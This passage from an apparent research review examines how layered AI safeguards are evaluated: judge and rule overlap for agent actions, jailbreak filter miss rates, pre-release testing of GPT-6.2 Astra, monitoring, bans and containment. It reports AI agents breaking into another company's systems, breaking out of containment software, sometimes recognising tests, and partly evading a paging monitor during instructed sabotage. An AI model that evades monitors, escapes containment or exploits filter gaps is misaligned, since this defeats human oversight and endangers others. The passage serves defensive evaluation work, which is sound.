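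None of this changes the main result, since no plausible grading error could explain the difference between 74% and 3%. But the differences among the other six safeguards are much smaller and could be due to grading errors, so a developer who used them to decide which layers to keep could be misled.

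## Measurements on fixed sets of test cases

With a fixed set of test cases, testers run every layer on the same inputs, so they can count the misses that layers share. This overlap is hard to see when an attack adapts to each safeguard, because each one then receives different prompts. The disadvantage of a fixed set is that it doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the layers.

### One set of rules and four judges

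Yang used fixed cases to test safeguards for AI agents, which are models that act on a computer, for example by running commands or changing files. Each layer checks a proposed action before the agent carries it out and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review (send it to a human). One layer is a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text. The other four are chat models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

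The test set has 1,119 actions. Yang measured misses on the 560 that the layers should block and false alarms on the 379 that they should allow. The rest deserve only a warning and count towards neither. Yang hid the written description of each case from the judges, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the threat. When a fifth judge was allowed to read the descriptions, its misses on one part of the test set fell from seven to zero.

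The rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% (seven actions) did. Haiku also missed 10.5%. If its misses were independent of Opus's, 1.1% of the actions would get past both, but 5.2% (29 actions) did.

Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, the rules missed 12% and Haiku missed 49%. The rules' miss rate was about the same as on the other actions, while Haiku's was about eight times as high.

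These figures count "review" as a catch, while Yang's strict definition counts it as a miss. Under the strict definition, any two of the four judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent layers that would let the same share of actions through. The lowest possible values for these pairs were between 1.01 and 1.17, so a second judge helped, but not much. The rules plus one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers, more than the 1.65 for all four judges together. The four judges let 19 actions through, and adding the rules reduced this to two.

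Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Yang tested the fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three parts of the test set, and pairing it with any one of the other judges was equivalent to having 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

It is unclear why the judges' misses overlap so much. Some actions are harder for every judge, and Yang estimates that this explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the definition of a miss and the measure of difficulty. The rest could be due to difficulty that the measure didn't capture, so it isn't evidence that the judges share a particular flaw.

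### What another layer adds to three judges

Yang also asked how much each layer would add to a stack of three judges. For each of the four ways to choose three of the four judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that the three let through and another layer would catch. The table adds up the four counts, so the same action can be counted more than once.

| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Leaks caught, review = miss | Leaks caught, review = catch |
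|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rules with an extra pack | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

(The miss rates count "review" as a miss.)

The extra pack, which contains rules for cloud services, cut the rules' miss rate by 20%. That would look like solid progress in a component test, but the stack let through exactly the same actions as before. Nearly all of the improvement occurred on one part of the test set, where all four judges had already caught every action the pack newly caught.

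The blocklist had by far the worst miss rate, but it still caught a few actions that three judges had let through. Miss rates do matter, since the much more accurate rules caught almost ten times as many of these actions. But the rules and the average judge had nearly the same miss rate, and under the strict definition the rules added about four times as much as the average judge, so a developer who chose layers by miss rate alone would have no reason to prefer the rules.

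### What counts as a miss

GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The other judges did so on two to 17, and the rules on three. Whether these verdicts count as catches therefore matters much more for GPT-5.5 than for any other layer. Yang lists five conclusions that changed when "review" became a miss:

- GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, so it went from the best judge by far to an ordinary one.
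- Its misses had seemed to overlap least with those of the other judges, but this difference disappeared.
- As a fourth judge, it caught 13 actions that the other three had missed, instead of 21.
- The apparent benefit of pairing it with a judge from another company fell by about half.
- On one part of the test set, pairs of rules and a judge beat pairs of judges by a statistically significant margin in all 12 comparisons, instead of six.

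Yang calls all five reversals, although some are closer to changes of degree. Each time, the lenient definition made GPT-5.5 look better.

Which definition is right depends on the product. A "review" verdict is a miss if nobody reads the queue and the action goes ahead, but it is usually a catch if a careful person reads every case. The human reviewer is another layer with its own miss rate, which Yang had no data to estimate. Yang reports both results, which at least shows how much depends on the reviewer.

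The results of chatbot tests can also depend on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and judged the answers in several ways. One group of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a keyword search, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that followed published scoring instructions.

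The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times without changing it, the success rate was 100% when judged by keywords and 50% when judged by the language model's scores. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers say what they counted as a success and how many attempts the attacker had.

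### How far the result for rules and judges holds

The rate at which the rules and a judge both missed a case was close to the product of their separate miss rates, but Yang did not establish that their misses are independent. Before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, Yang set the strongest association that would still count as independence. The data were too imprecise to show that any pair fell within that limit. All four pairs of rules and a judge met a second, looser criterion, but so did a pair of judges whose misses clearly overlapped. Yang therefore rejected that criterion, as planned.

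The match between 1.3% and 1.4% is also partly due to the mix of cases in the test set. The correlation between the rules' misses and Opus's misses was about −0.02 over the whole set, but about 0.1 in two of its three parts. The rules did worst on the part where Opus did best, which pulled the overall correlation down. These correlations are all small enough to be due to chance, but a modest overlap remains possible.

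The origin of the cases is a bigger concern. Of the 1,119 actions, 300 came from the rule system's own benchmark, which its developers had used to tune the rules. The same team wrote another 630 and added a rule whenever one exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these two parts. Yang also wrote the reports that introduced the rule system.

The other 189 actions cover areas such as cloud services and databases, which the default rules were not written for. The rules missed 52.9% in these areas. Even if their misses were independent of a judge's, the rules would let through about half of what the judge missed.

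Yang ran a further check on 558 risky scripts collected by another team. Under the strict definition, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. Pairs of rules and a judge were about halfway between complete overlap and independence, whereas in the main result they were nearly independent. They still did better than pairs of judges.

Miss rates also depended on the version of the judge. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and raised four false alarms, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76. The version wasn't the only cause, since an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and six false alarms. Yang had asked for Opus 5 throughout, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the model name in the log showed the switch. The general pattern of overlap stayed the same despite these changes, but a developer who relies on a judge's miss rate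 should record which model answered each call.

### The same prompts with and without filters

Other studies send published jailbreak prompts to a bare model with its refusal training in place, and then put filters around it. If the filters can only block, the two results have a simple relationship:

$$\text{success with filters} = \text{success on the bare model} \times m$$

Here $m$ is the filters' miss rate on the attacks that succeed against the bare model. The bare-model result overstates the danger of these prompts by a factor of 20 if $m$ is 5%, and not at all if $m$ is 100%.

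The studies differ in the filters and attacks they tested. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) collected jailbreaks that had worked on ChatGLM3-6B, a small chat model, and used the same filter to check both prompts and answers. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three filters on 2,215 prompts and conversations aimed at Llama-3-8B. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used jailbreak versions of 100 harmful requests to test a filter that reads a model's internal attention patterns. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested combinations of filters against five attacks, mainly on the older models Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

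| Study | Filters | Successful attacks missed ($m$) |
|---|---|---|
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | Two on the prompt, two others on the answer | 5% |
| Chang and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 on both | 35% |
| Chang and colleagues | OpenAI Moderation on both | 54% |
| Min and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 on the prompt | 65% |
| Luo and colleagues | Attention-based score on the prompt | 85% |
| Min and colleagues | GradSafe on the prompt | 98% |
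| Min and colleagues | JBShield on the prompt | 100% |

The studies used different models, attacks and graders, so the table isn't a ranking of products. It does show that adding a filter may reduce the danger a great deal or not at all.

On average, GradSafe blocked 38% of each attack's prompts and JBShield blocked 23%. But attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time on the model alone, 10.8% with GradSafe and 11.0% with JBShield, so the model would have refused nearly all the prompts they blocked on its own.

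Even Llama Guard 3, which blocked 61% and lowered the success rate to 7.1%, mostly caught prompts that would have failed anyway. Blocking the same share of each attack at random would have lowered the rate to about 4.9%. (Random blocking would also refuse most harmless requests, while Llama Guard 3 refused fewer than 2%.)

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern. Of their 100 jailbreaks, 27 worked on the model without the filter. The filter stopped 31 of the 73 that had failed but only four of the 27 that had worked. It used the model's internal state to score how harmful a prompt looked, and when they investigated, they found that the jailbreaks that worked tended to look less harmful.

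A score trained to predict which prompts would succeed was set to let through the same share of prompts as the original filter. Only 6% of the prompts it let through led to harmful answers, compared with 35% for the original filter. These figures are imprecise because there were only 27 successes, but the result is a good reason to tune filters on attacks that the model actually answers.

### When a second filter helps

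In Chang and colleagues' study, checking the answer with the same filter that checked the prompt added little. OpenAI Moderation missed 56.2% of the successful jailbreaks when it checked the prompts, and caught only 3.1% of those when it checked the answers. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% when it checked the prompts, and caught 13.7% of those when it checked the answers.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* combined a pair of input filters with a different pair of output filters. The input pair cut attack success by 82% when used alone, and the output pair cut it by 84%. Together they cut it by 95%. If their effects had multiplied, about 2.9% of the original attack success would have remained, but 5.4% did. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks, with up to 80 tries per request, but adding the second pair clearly reduced attack success further.

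The same combination cut attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer models. It also raised false refusals from zero to about 8% and 7%, respectively, on 250 harmless but deliberately borderline prompts.

### Getting past a filter is not the same as doing harm

A survey of jailbreak filters, *SoK* (2025), distinguishes the attack success rate from the *pass-guardrail rate*, the share of attempts that the filter lets through. The model may still refuse a prompt that passes the filter. In one test in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, 27% of an attack's prompts passed OpenAI's filter on both input and output, but the attack never succeeded on the model.

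That study reports success on the bare model and passage through the filters separately, so readers can't calculate exactly how often an attack would beat both, only that the rate can't exceed the lower of the two. One attack succeeded on the bare Mistral-7B 98% of the time, but only 8% of its prompts passed Llama Guard's input and output checks, so at most 8% could have beaten the filtered system. Another succeeded on the bare GPT-4o 71% of the time, but at most 13% of its prompts could have succeeded with Llama Guard in place, and at most 41% with OpenAI's filter. A bare-model result can therefore overestimate an attack's success much more for one product than for another that runs the same model.

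Low pass rates can also be meaningless. A filter called PromptGuard stopped nearly every jailbreak in many of the tests, but it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts the study used for comparison, while Llama Guard flagged 6% of them.

The gap between passing a filter and doing harm can be even wider when harm requires a physical action. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o control a simulated household robot and tried to make it do dangerous things using five published attacks. The harm happened in 47.7% of cases without a filter and in 5.75% to 35.6% of cases with one.

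One of these filters, RoboGuard, failed to intervene in 82% of the attacks, but harm occurred in only 24%. Harm fell by more than the share of attacks that RoboGuard stopped. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to send a risky plan back for changes. The filter with the lowest rate of harm, RoboSafe, blocked 91% of safe instructions. With it, the robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a filter.

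### What published prompts leave untested

Bare-model results overstate the risk most when the filters catch attacks that the model would have answered and the attackers keep using the same prompts. Published jailbreaks make this reuse look more likely than it is. The people who wrote them usually wanted to beat a model's refusal training and had no reason to hide from a filter. An attacker facing a real product does have a reason to hide, and the attack that McKenzie and colleagues designed for pipelines showed how much difference this can make. A low $m$ on published prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well the filters will do against new ones.

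Fixed prompts also become less useful as models improve. In pilot runs for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the attacks almost never succeeded on the strongest commercial models, so the filters had almost nothing to stop. If no prompt in the set succeeds on the bare model, $m$ is undefined, and the stack gets a perfect score whether or not its filters are switched on.

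## What developers and evaluators report about deployed systems

A commercial system can get a perfect score while one of its layers is broken. In October 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found an example in GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks before OpenAI released it.

### A model that stopped refusing behind its filters

For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of the same model with different safeguards. One test asks an AI agent to help evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, which the agent should refuse to do every time.

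| Safeguards in place | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The model's own refusals, first version | 2.1% |
| The model's own refusals, updated version | 100% |
| All production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests with their filters off, so the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra had lost nearly all of that protection. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied the updated version. The production safeguards blocked every request before and after the repair, so an end-to-end test would not have revealed the problem.

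The comparison also gives unusually good evidence about the filters, because a model that works properly leaves its filters few cases to catch. The first version of the model would have complied with about 98% of the requests, and the filters blocked them all. SecureBio could therefore measure the filters' conditional miss rate on nearly the full set of requests, and on this test it was zero.

Despite the zero observed misses, the filters' true miss rate could still be as high as 6% if there were only 47 attempts, the minimum implied by a refusal rate of 2.1%. The requests also came from a benchmark, whereas an attacker would try to disguise theirs. The comparison also doesn't show which filter blocked the requests. OpenAI's production stack contains several, and one of them could have been failing completely without changing the result. Finding out would require an ablation test on the filters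 themselves.

With the updated version, the same test can no longer show how well the filters back up the model, because the model misses nothing.

How much did the fault matter? Suppose an attacker finds a wording that gets past the filters 5% of the time. If the model refuses only 2.1% of what reaches it, 4.9% of the attempts succeed. If the model refuses 80%, only 1% do. SecureBio adds that developers may switch filters off for trusted users, who would then have only the model's refusals in front of them. (OpenAI says that its access programmes keep some monitoring and still block the most dangerous kinds of help, so these users would not necessarily have met an unguarded model.)

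The 2.1% figure also makes the first version look somewhat worse than it was. In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio reasonably did not count these cases as refusals, because the user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence. But this is not as bad as helping with the original request.

### What the figures for GPT-6 Astra measure

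OpenAI reports results from several configurations in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. BioTIER is a SecureBio test that mixes harmless biology requests with ones a model should refuse.

| What was running | Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model with refusal training | Severe biology jailbreaks refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
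| Bare model with refusal training | Cyber jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Model with safeguards | Hazardous BioTIER requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Model with safeguards | Harmless BioTIER requests answered | 99% | 95.3% |
| Standard access | Exploit-creation tasks completed | 5% | 2.4% |
| Daybreak Blue access | Exploit-creation tasks completed | 90% | 92% |
| Standard access | Cyber red-teaming tasks completed | 8% | 7.4% |
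| Daybreak Blue access | Cyber red-teaming tasks completed | 66% | 76.9% |

Comparisons along a row are fair, but most comparisons down a column are not. For example, the tests in the first row ran without the production filters, and their prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to beat its earlier models. The results therefore don't show that nine out of ten jailbreaks could get dangerous biology out of GPT-5.6 Sol as a product, and the earlier models' low scores are partly a result of how OpenAI built the test.

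The same choice of prompts may make GPT-6 Astra look better than it is, since nobody wrote them to beat it. OpenAI sensibly generated half of them with an attacker that had not contributed to the model's training data. It also ran adaptive attackers that conversed with the model and adjusted to its answers. In that evaluation, a model allowed $n$ attempts passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors here too, and this result is stronger evidence than the one from the fixed prompts.

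The scores for the bare model and the safeguarded one don't show what the filters contribute, because they come from different tests. On OpenAI's own biology prompts, the bare model's answers were safe 99.8% of the time in the most severe category and 97.0% of the time for dual-use requests, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. On BioTIER, the model with safeguards refused only 82.9% of what it should have refused. Filters that can only block can't make a system refuse less often, so the gap must come from the choice of requests and the scoring. SecureBio and OpenAI may draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable help in different places, and an answer can be safe without being a refusal. Measuring what the filters add would require running the same requests with and without them, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

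In the BioTIER results, the safeguarded product refused more hazardous requests with the newer model than with the older one, and the share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose from 1% to 4.7%. Because the model and its safeguards both changed between releases, we can't determine from these figures which of them caused either change.

OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its filters "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is better than training both on the same examples, but both may still miss the same attacks, because some disguises are probably hard for either to recognise. Eckhardt and Lee showed a similar problem in separately developed software. Only tests that record how both layers respond to the same attacks can show how much the separation helped.

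### Attacks on the assembled system

OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. It retried old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and searched automatically for new ones. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours for the target model alone. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. The automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

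Four private red-teaming companies also attacked the system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, and then whether the model is still good at the task, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers too poor to be useful. This is a fair way to rank attacks by danger, but the result does not rule out jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria.

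The companies could see which stage of the stack had blocked an attempt, which an ordinary customer can't. This helps them attack more efficiently, and it also gives the developer something close to a component test during an end-to-end test. But if an output check blocks nothing in thousands of attempts, the developer can't tell from this feedback alone whether the earlier layers are catching everything or the check doesn't work.

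Running safeguards in observation-only mode, where they record what they would have stopped without stopping it, avoids this problem. OpenAI did this in the bait test it built after its agents broke into another company's systems. A single run can show how the model behaves and which layers would have caught it, including layers that would have had nothing to check if a filter had been blocking. This mode is only suitable for simulated environments, since nothing prevents the harm while the safeguards are only recording.

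GPT-6 Astra never acted on the bait in these tests. This result is encouraging, but the model may sometimes recognise that it is being tested. When OpenAI had it redo tasks from real internal coding work, its reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 8.8% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI now warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

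### Testing with the safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes turn safeguards off to test what a model can do without them. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attempts by three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, to compromise a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

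According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. This result implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. It doesn't measure the chance that a member of the public could use the model to do the same to a real company, because that person would first have to get past the safeguards and would then face defenders who might notice.

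The result still matters to anyone assessing the safeguards, because an attacker gains more from each miss when the model behind the filters is more capable. Filters that were good enough for GPT-5.6 Sol might not be for GPT-6.2 Astra, even with the same miss rates.

Testing with the safeguards off also makes failures easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the network is therefore evidence that it lacked the ability and didn't just refuse. Refusals can also distort trends across models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that refuse the questions.

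Evaluators can partly correct for refusals by leaving out the questions a model refused. On a set of questions about why laboratory experiments went wrong, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% when adjusted for refusals. If OpenAI made the adjustment in this way, the model refused about 24% of the questions. Both scores are above OpenAI's warning threshold of 36.4%, but only the adjusted score would have exceeded a threshold of 50%.

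The adjusted score is also biased, because a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, so the score describes its ability on the less dangerous ones. A helpful-only model avoids this bias. In OpenAI's tests of advanced biological design, such a model did slightly better than the released one at predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in a protein (0.35 against 0.40). The helpful-only model evidently differs from the released one in more than its refusals, though small differences in score could come from the extra training or from chance. OpenAI sensibly reports the higher score for the protein test.

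### Bans and alerts

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the stack, including access controls and monitoring after release.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra goes further in some respects, since it includes attacks on the assembled system. But the criticism applies to its account bans. OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer than about a determined person who gets many, because it expects making a biological weapon to take repeated, tailored troubleshooting. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow such a person down. The card's section on suspicious accounts describes how OpenAI can respond, from closer monitoring to a ban, but gives no figures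 for how quickly or reliably it does so.

Those figures could matter as much as the filters' miss rate. If the safeguards let through 2% of requests, an attacker who needed 50 useful answers would have to send 2,500 requests on average. That would take roughly 120 accounts if OpenAI banned each one after 20 blocked requests, but only five if it banned them after 500. A test of individual requests would show the same 2% in both cases.

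Tests of individual requests also miss harm that a user causes by combining the answers to several harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's cyber threat model includes people who combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products. Each request in such a campaign might be fine to answer on its own, so answering all of them would count as correct in a test that labels each request separately.

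Monitoring can fail even after it detects a problem. In one set of tests, OpenAI told GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, to carry out sabotage and avoid the monitors. It almost never got past a sensitive monitor built for the test environment, which had access to everything the model did. OpenAI's production monitoring assigns each problem a priority and pages the security team for the highest one, which GPT-6 Sol had some success at avoiding. The two results come from different monitors, so the paging step may not explain the whole gap. But a test that measures only detection leaves out how problems are prioritized, which affects the response.

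This part of a stack is hard to test before release, because the relevant behaviour unfolds over weeks and involves real staff. Developers could still publish some measurements after release, such as how long banned accounts had been active, or how often reviewers find a serious case that the automatic system ranked too low. These measurements would leave out misusers the developer never detects, but they would still be much better than a list of possible responses.

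### One model with several stacks

The GovAI report recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration, not just once per model. It also recommends including results on how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how capable the model is when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

GPT-6 Astra is a good example of why test results should be reported by configuration, because even a single layer can work differently across its interfaces. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that the model is acting against its user's wishes. The monitor can pause a conversation in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some requests through the Responses API, which developers can use to build their own products on OpenAI's models, carry no record linking them to earlier requests. The monitor can raise an alert about these requests but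 can't connect them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Astra in the older Chat Completions API, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. An end-to-end test in ChatGPT would therefore be poor evidence of how well the safeguards work in either of these other cases.

The stack also depends on the user. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a model that refuses more, and approved defenders get one that refuses less. Daybreak Blue still has substantial safeguards. With that access, GPT-6 Astra completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work. Daybreak Blue results therefore don't show everything the model can do, nor do they describe the public product. OpenAI's pre-release announcement clearly stated that the relevant results came from Daybreak Blue access and not the default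 configuration.

Results also do not carry over between models with similar names. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna have the safeguards that OpenAI designed for the previous generation. Without any filters, Sol refused 81% of the severe biology jailbreaks and Luna refused 73%. GPT-6 Astra refused 98% of the same jailbreaks. For GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biological research, OpenAI published a separate *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) with its own sections on safeguards and trusted access. The GovAI recommendation calls for this kind of separation.

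The same issue caused a political dispute over Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos. SecureBio says US officials feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions. Testing Mythos couldn't have shown whether Fable's additional safeguards would hold. According to SecureBio, the officials raised their concerns in informal talks, with no established process for weighing the evidence.

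### When results change without a new model

Even a result for the right product can go out of date, according to *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, published in August 2026 by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A result describes a particular system under a particular test procedure. The system includes the model's instructions, settings, tools and safeguards, and changing any of these can alter the result without a new model release. NTI gives the example of the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Changing it from "max" to "high" can change a score, but evaluators don't always report which one they used.

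GPT-6.2 Astra changed more sharply. With its filters off, its refusal rate on the screening test rose from 2.1% to 100% within about a week, and both versions had the same name. A report that gave only the model's name and refusal rate would be useless to someone trying to reproduce the result.

Changes to the test can have a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of runs in OpenAI's original bait test and 59.6% in a slightly updated version a few weeks later. The difference could be chance, but a reader who saw the two figures without an explanation might think the model had become worse. OpenAI also had to correct GPT-6 Astra's scores on a test of medical answers because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

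The reverse also happens, when a new model makes an unchanged layer less effective. OpenAI keeps its agents inside several layers of containment. It tested models against the same 22 pieces of software, which resemble those in the first layer. GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one and GPT-6 Astra broke through ten, raising the failure rate from 4.5% to 45.5%. OpenAI says that its security doesn't depend on this layer because further barriers surround it. But those barriers now have to stop more breakouts, and their test results may predate a model this capable.

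NTI also distinguishes capability evaluations, which estimate what a model or system can do, from safeguard evaluations, which test whether particular controls work in a particular configuration. A good safeguard result is not evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and a low capability score is meaningful only if the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance. Neither evaluation directly measures biological risk, which also depends on who the attacker is and on practical obstacles such as the need for materials and laboratory skills.

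### Protections that turned out to be missing

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a protection was missing where it was needed. One is the break-in by its own agents during a hacking evaluation. If OpenAI is right that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in, those safeguards weren't in force around the evaluation. Even if they had passed every test in the public product, they couldn't have stopped the break-in, because the model was running outside that product.

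OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It later extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra models with tools, and paused noncompliant work until it complied. These changes were a better remedy than testing the filters again, because the filters were not at fault. A developer also needs to list every place a model runs and check that the intended safeguards are active in each.

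In the other case, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, and the model succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A slightly weaker model might have failed at this second step, and the first result would then have overstated what it could do against real software.

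## Choosing what to test and combining the results

Anyone planning a safety test has to decide which part of the product is supposed to prevent the harm. Researchers disagree about how much the model itself can do to prevent it, and therefore about how much we can learn from testing the model.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that asking whether a model is safe usually makes no sense without saying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The email looks like any other work email, and the harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails at all.

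Narayanan and Kapoor make similar points about biology and disinformation. Someone working on a bioweapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about bioengineering. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They therefore want most defences, such as email scanners, to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They would still red-team models, but mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

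This is a good argument against relying on the model, but it also counts against many end-to-end tests. An output filter reads the same innocent-looking email as the model, so adding filters doesn't help. A safeguard can do better only if it has more information, such as who the user is or what else they have asked. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives. OpenAI's access programme for defenders also fits their view, because exploit code that is useful to a defender can be dangerous in someone else's hands.

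Other requests, such as SecureBio's test requests for help evading the checks on DNA orders, reveal their purpose. A model can reasonably refuse these without more context, so it is worth measuring whether it does.

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that researchers should give system-level safety priority over the robustness of models. The authors work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They use "system" more broadly than "stack", to include the product's users and the staff who run it. A model that is safe by itself can become dangerous when a product lets it run code or make payments. Many harmful projects also need a long series of answers, which gives the developer time to ban the user or fix the weakness. Tests of single answers ignore both possibilities. Because developers can respond in these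 ways, the authors consider it unrealistic to test a hosted product with an attack that needs unlimited, undisguised attempts.

### Why neither kind of test is enough

Testing only the assembled product leaves out attackers who don't use the product. If someone steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, the filters on the developer's servers no longer matter. Google DeepMind's approach, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), includes testing models for dangerous capabilities without any safeguards. Anyone with the weights can easily remove the model's refusals with some further training. Wang and colleagues likewise tell red-teamers to assume that such an attacker can retrain the model. Even an excellent test result for a model protected only by refusal training is therefore weak evidence that it is safe once its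 weights are public.

Filters also differ between products. CDT (2024), a US digital rights nonprofit, told the US AI Safety Institute that a developer's risk assessments and safeguards may not carry over to applications other companies build on its model.

A strong layer can also hide a weak one. Wang and colleagues make this point and recommend testing safeguards both independently and in a realistic deployment. They advocate system-level red-teaming, so there is less disagreement here than the slogans suggest.

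Testing only the parts, by contrast, misses how the layers interact in the assembled system that people use. Alotaibi and Ahmed found in their experiment that the assembled layers let through more attacks than predicted from the separate tests. They still recommend measuring each layer, because this takes few resources and shows which layers have any effect, but they advise against combining the results into an estimate for the whole system.

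Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, compared the two kinds of test directly by planting faults in a simulated stack. A first classifier blocked obvious attacks, allowed obviously harmless inputs and sent the borderline ones to a second classifier. A release rule then determined whether a "harmless" verdict from the second classifier was enough to let the input through. They looked for the faults in three ways:

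- a component test of how well the second classifier separated attacks from harmless inputs;
- an end-to-end test of whether the system's decisions had become significantly worse;
- a *substitution test*, which replaced the second classifier's verdicts with constant or random ones and checked whether the system did any worse without the real ones.

The table gives the number of configurations, out of 42, in which each test detected the fault.

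| Planted fault | Component test | End-to-end test | Substitution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores reversed | 36 | 31 | 31 |
| Classifier's scores mostly noise | 36 | 32 | 29 |
| Release rule never lets anything through | 0 | 20 | 42 |
| Classifier's threshold moved | 0 | 15 | 8 |

The component test was the best at finding a broken classifier. It couldn't detect the broken release rule, because the classifier was still working perfectly and the system was ignoring its answers. It also missed the moved threshold, but that is partly a matter of design, since it measured how the classifier ranked inputs and not where it drew the line. The end-to-end test did best on the moved threshold. (This was close to guaranteed, because that test defines a fault as a significant worsening of the system's decisions.)

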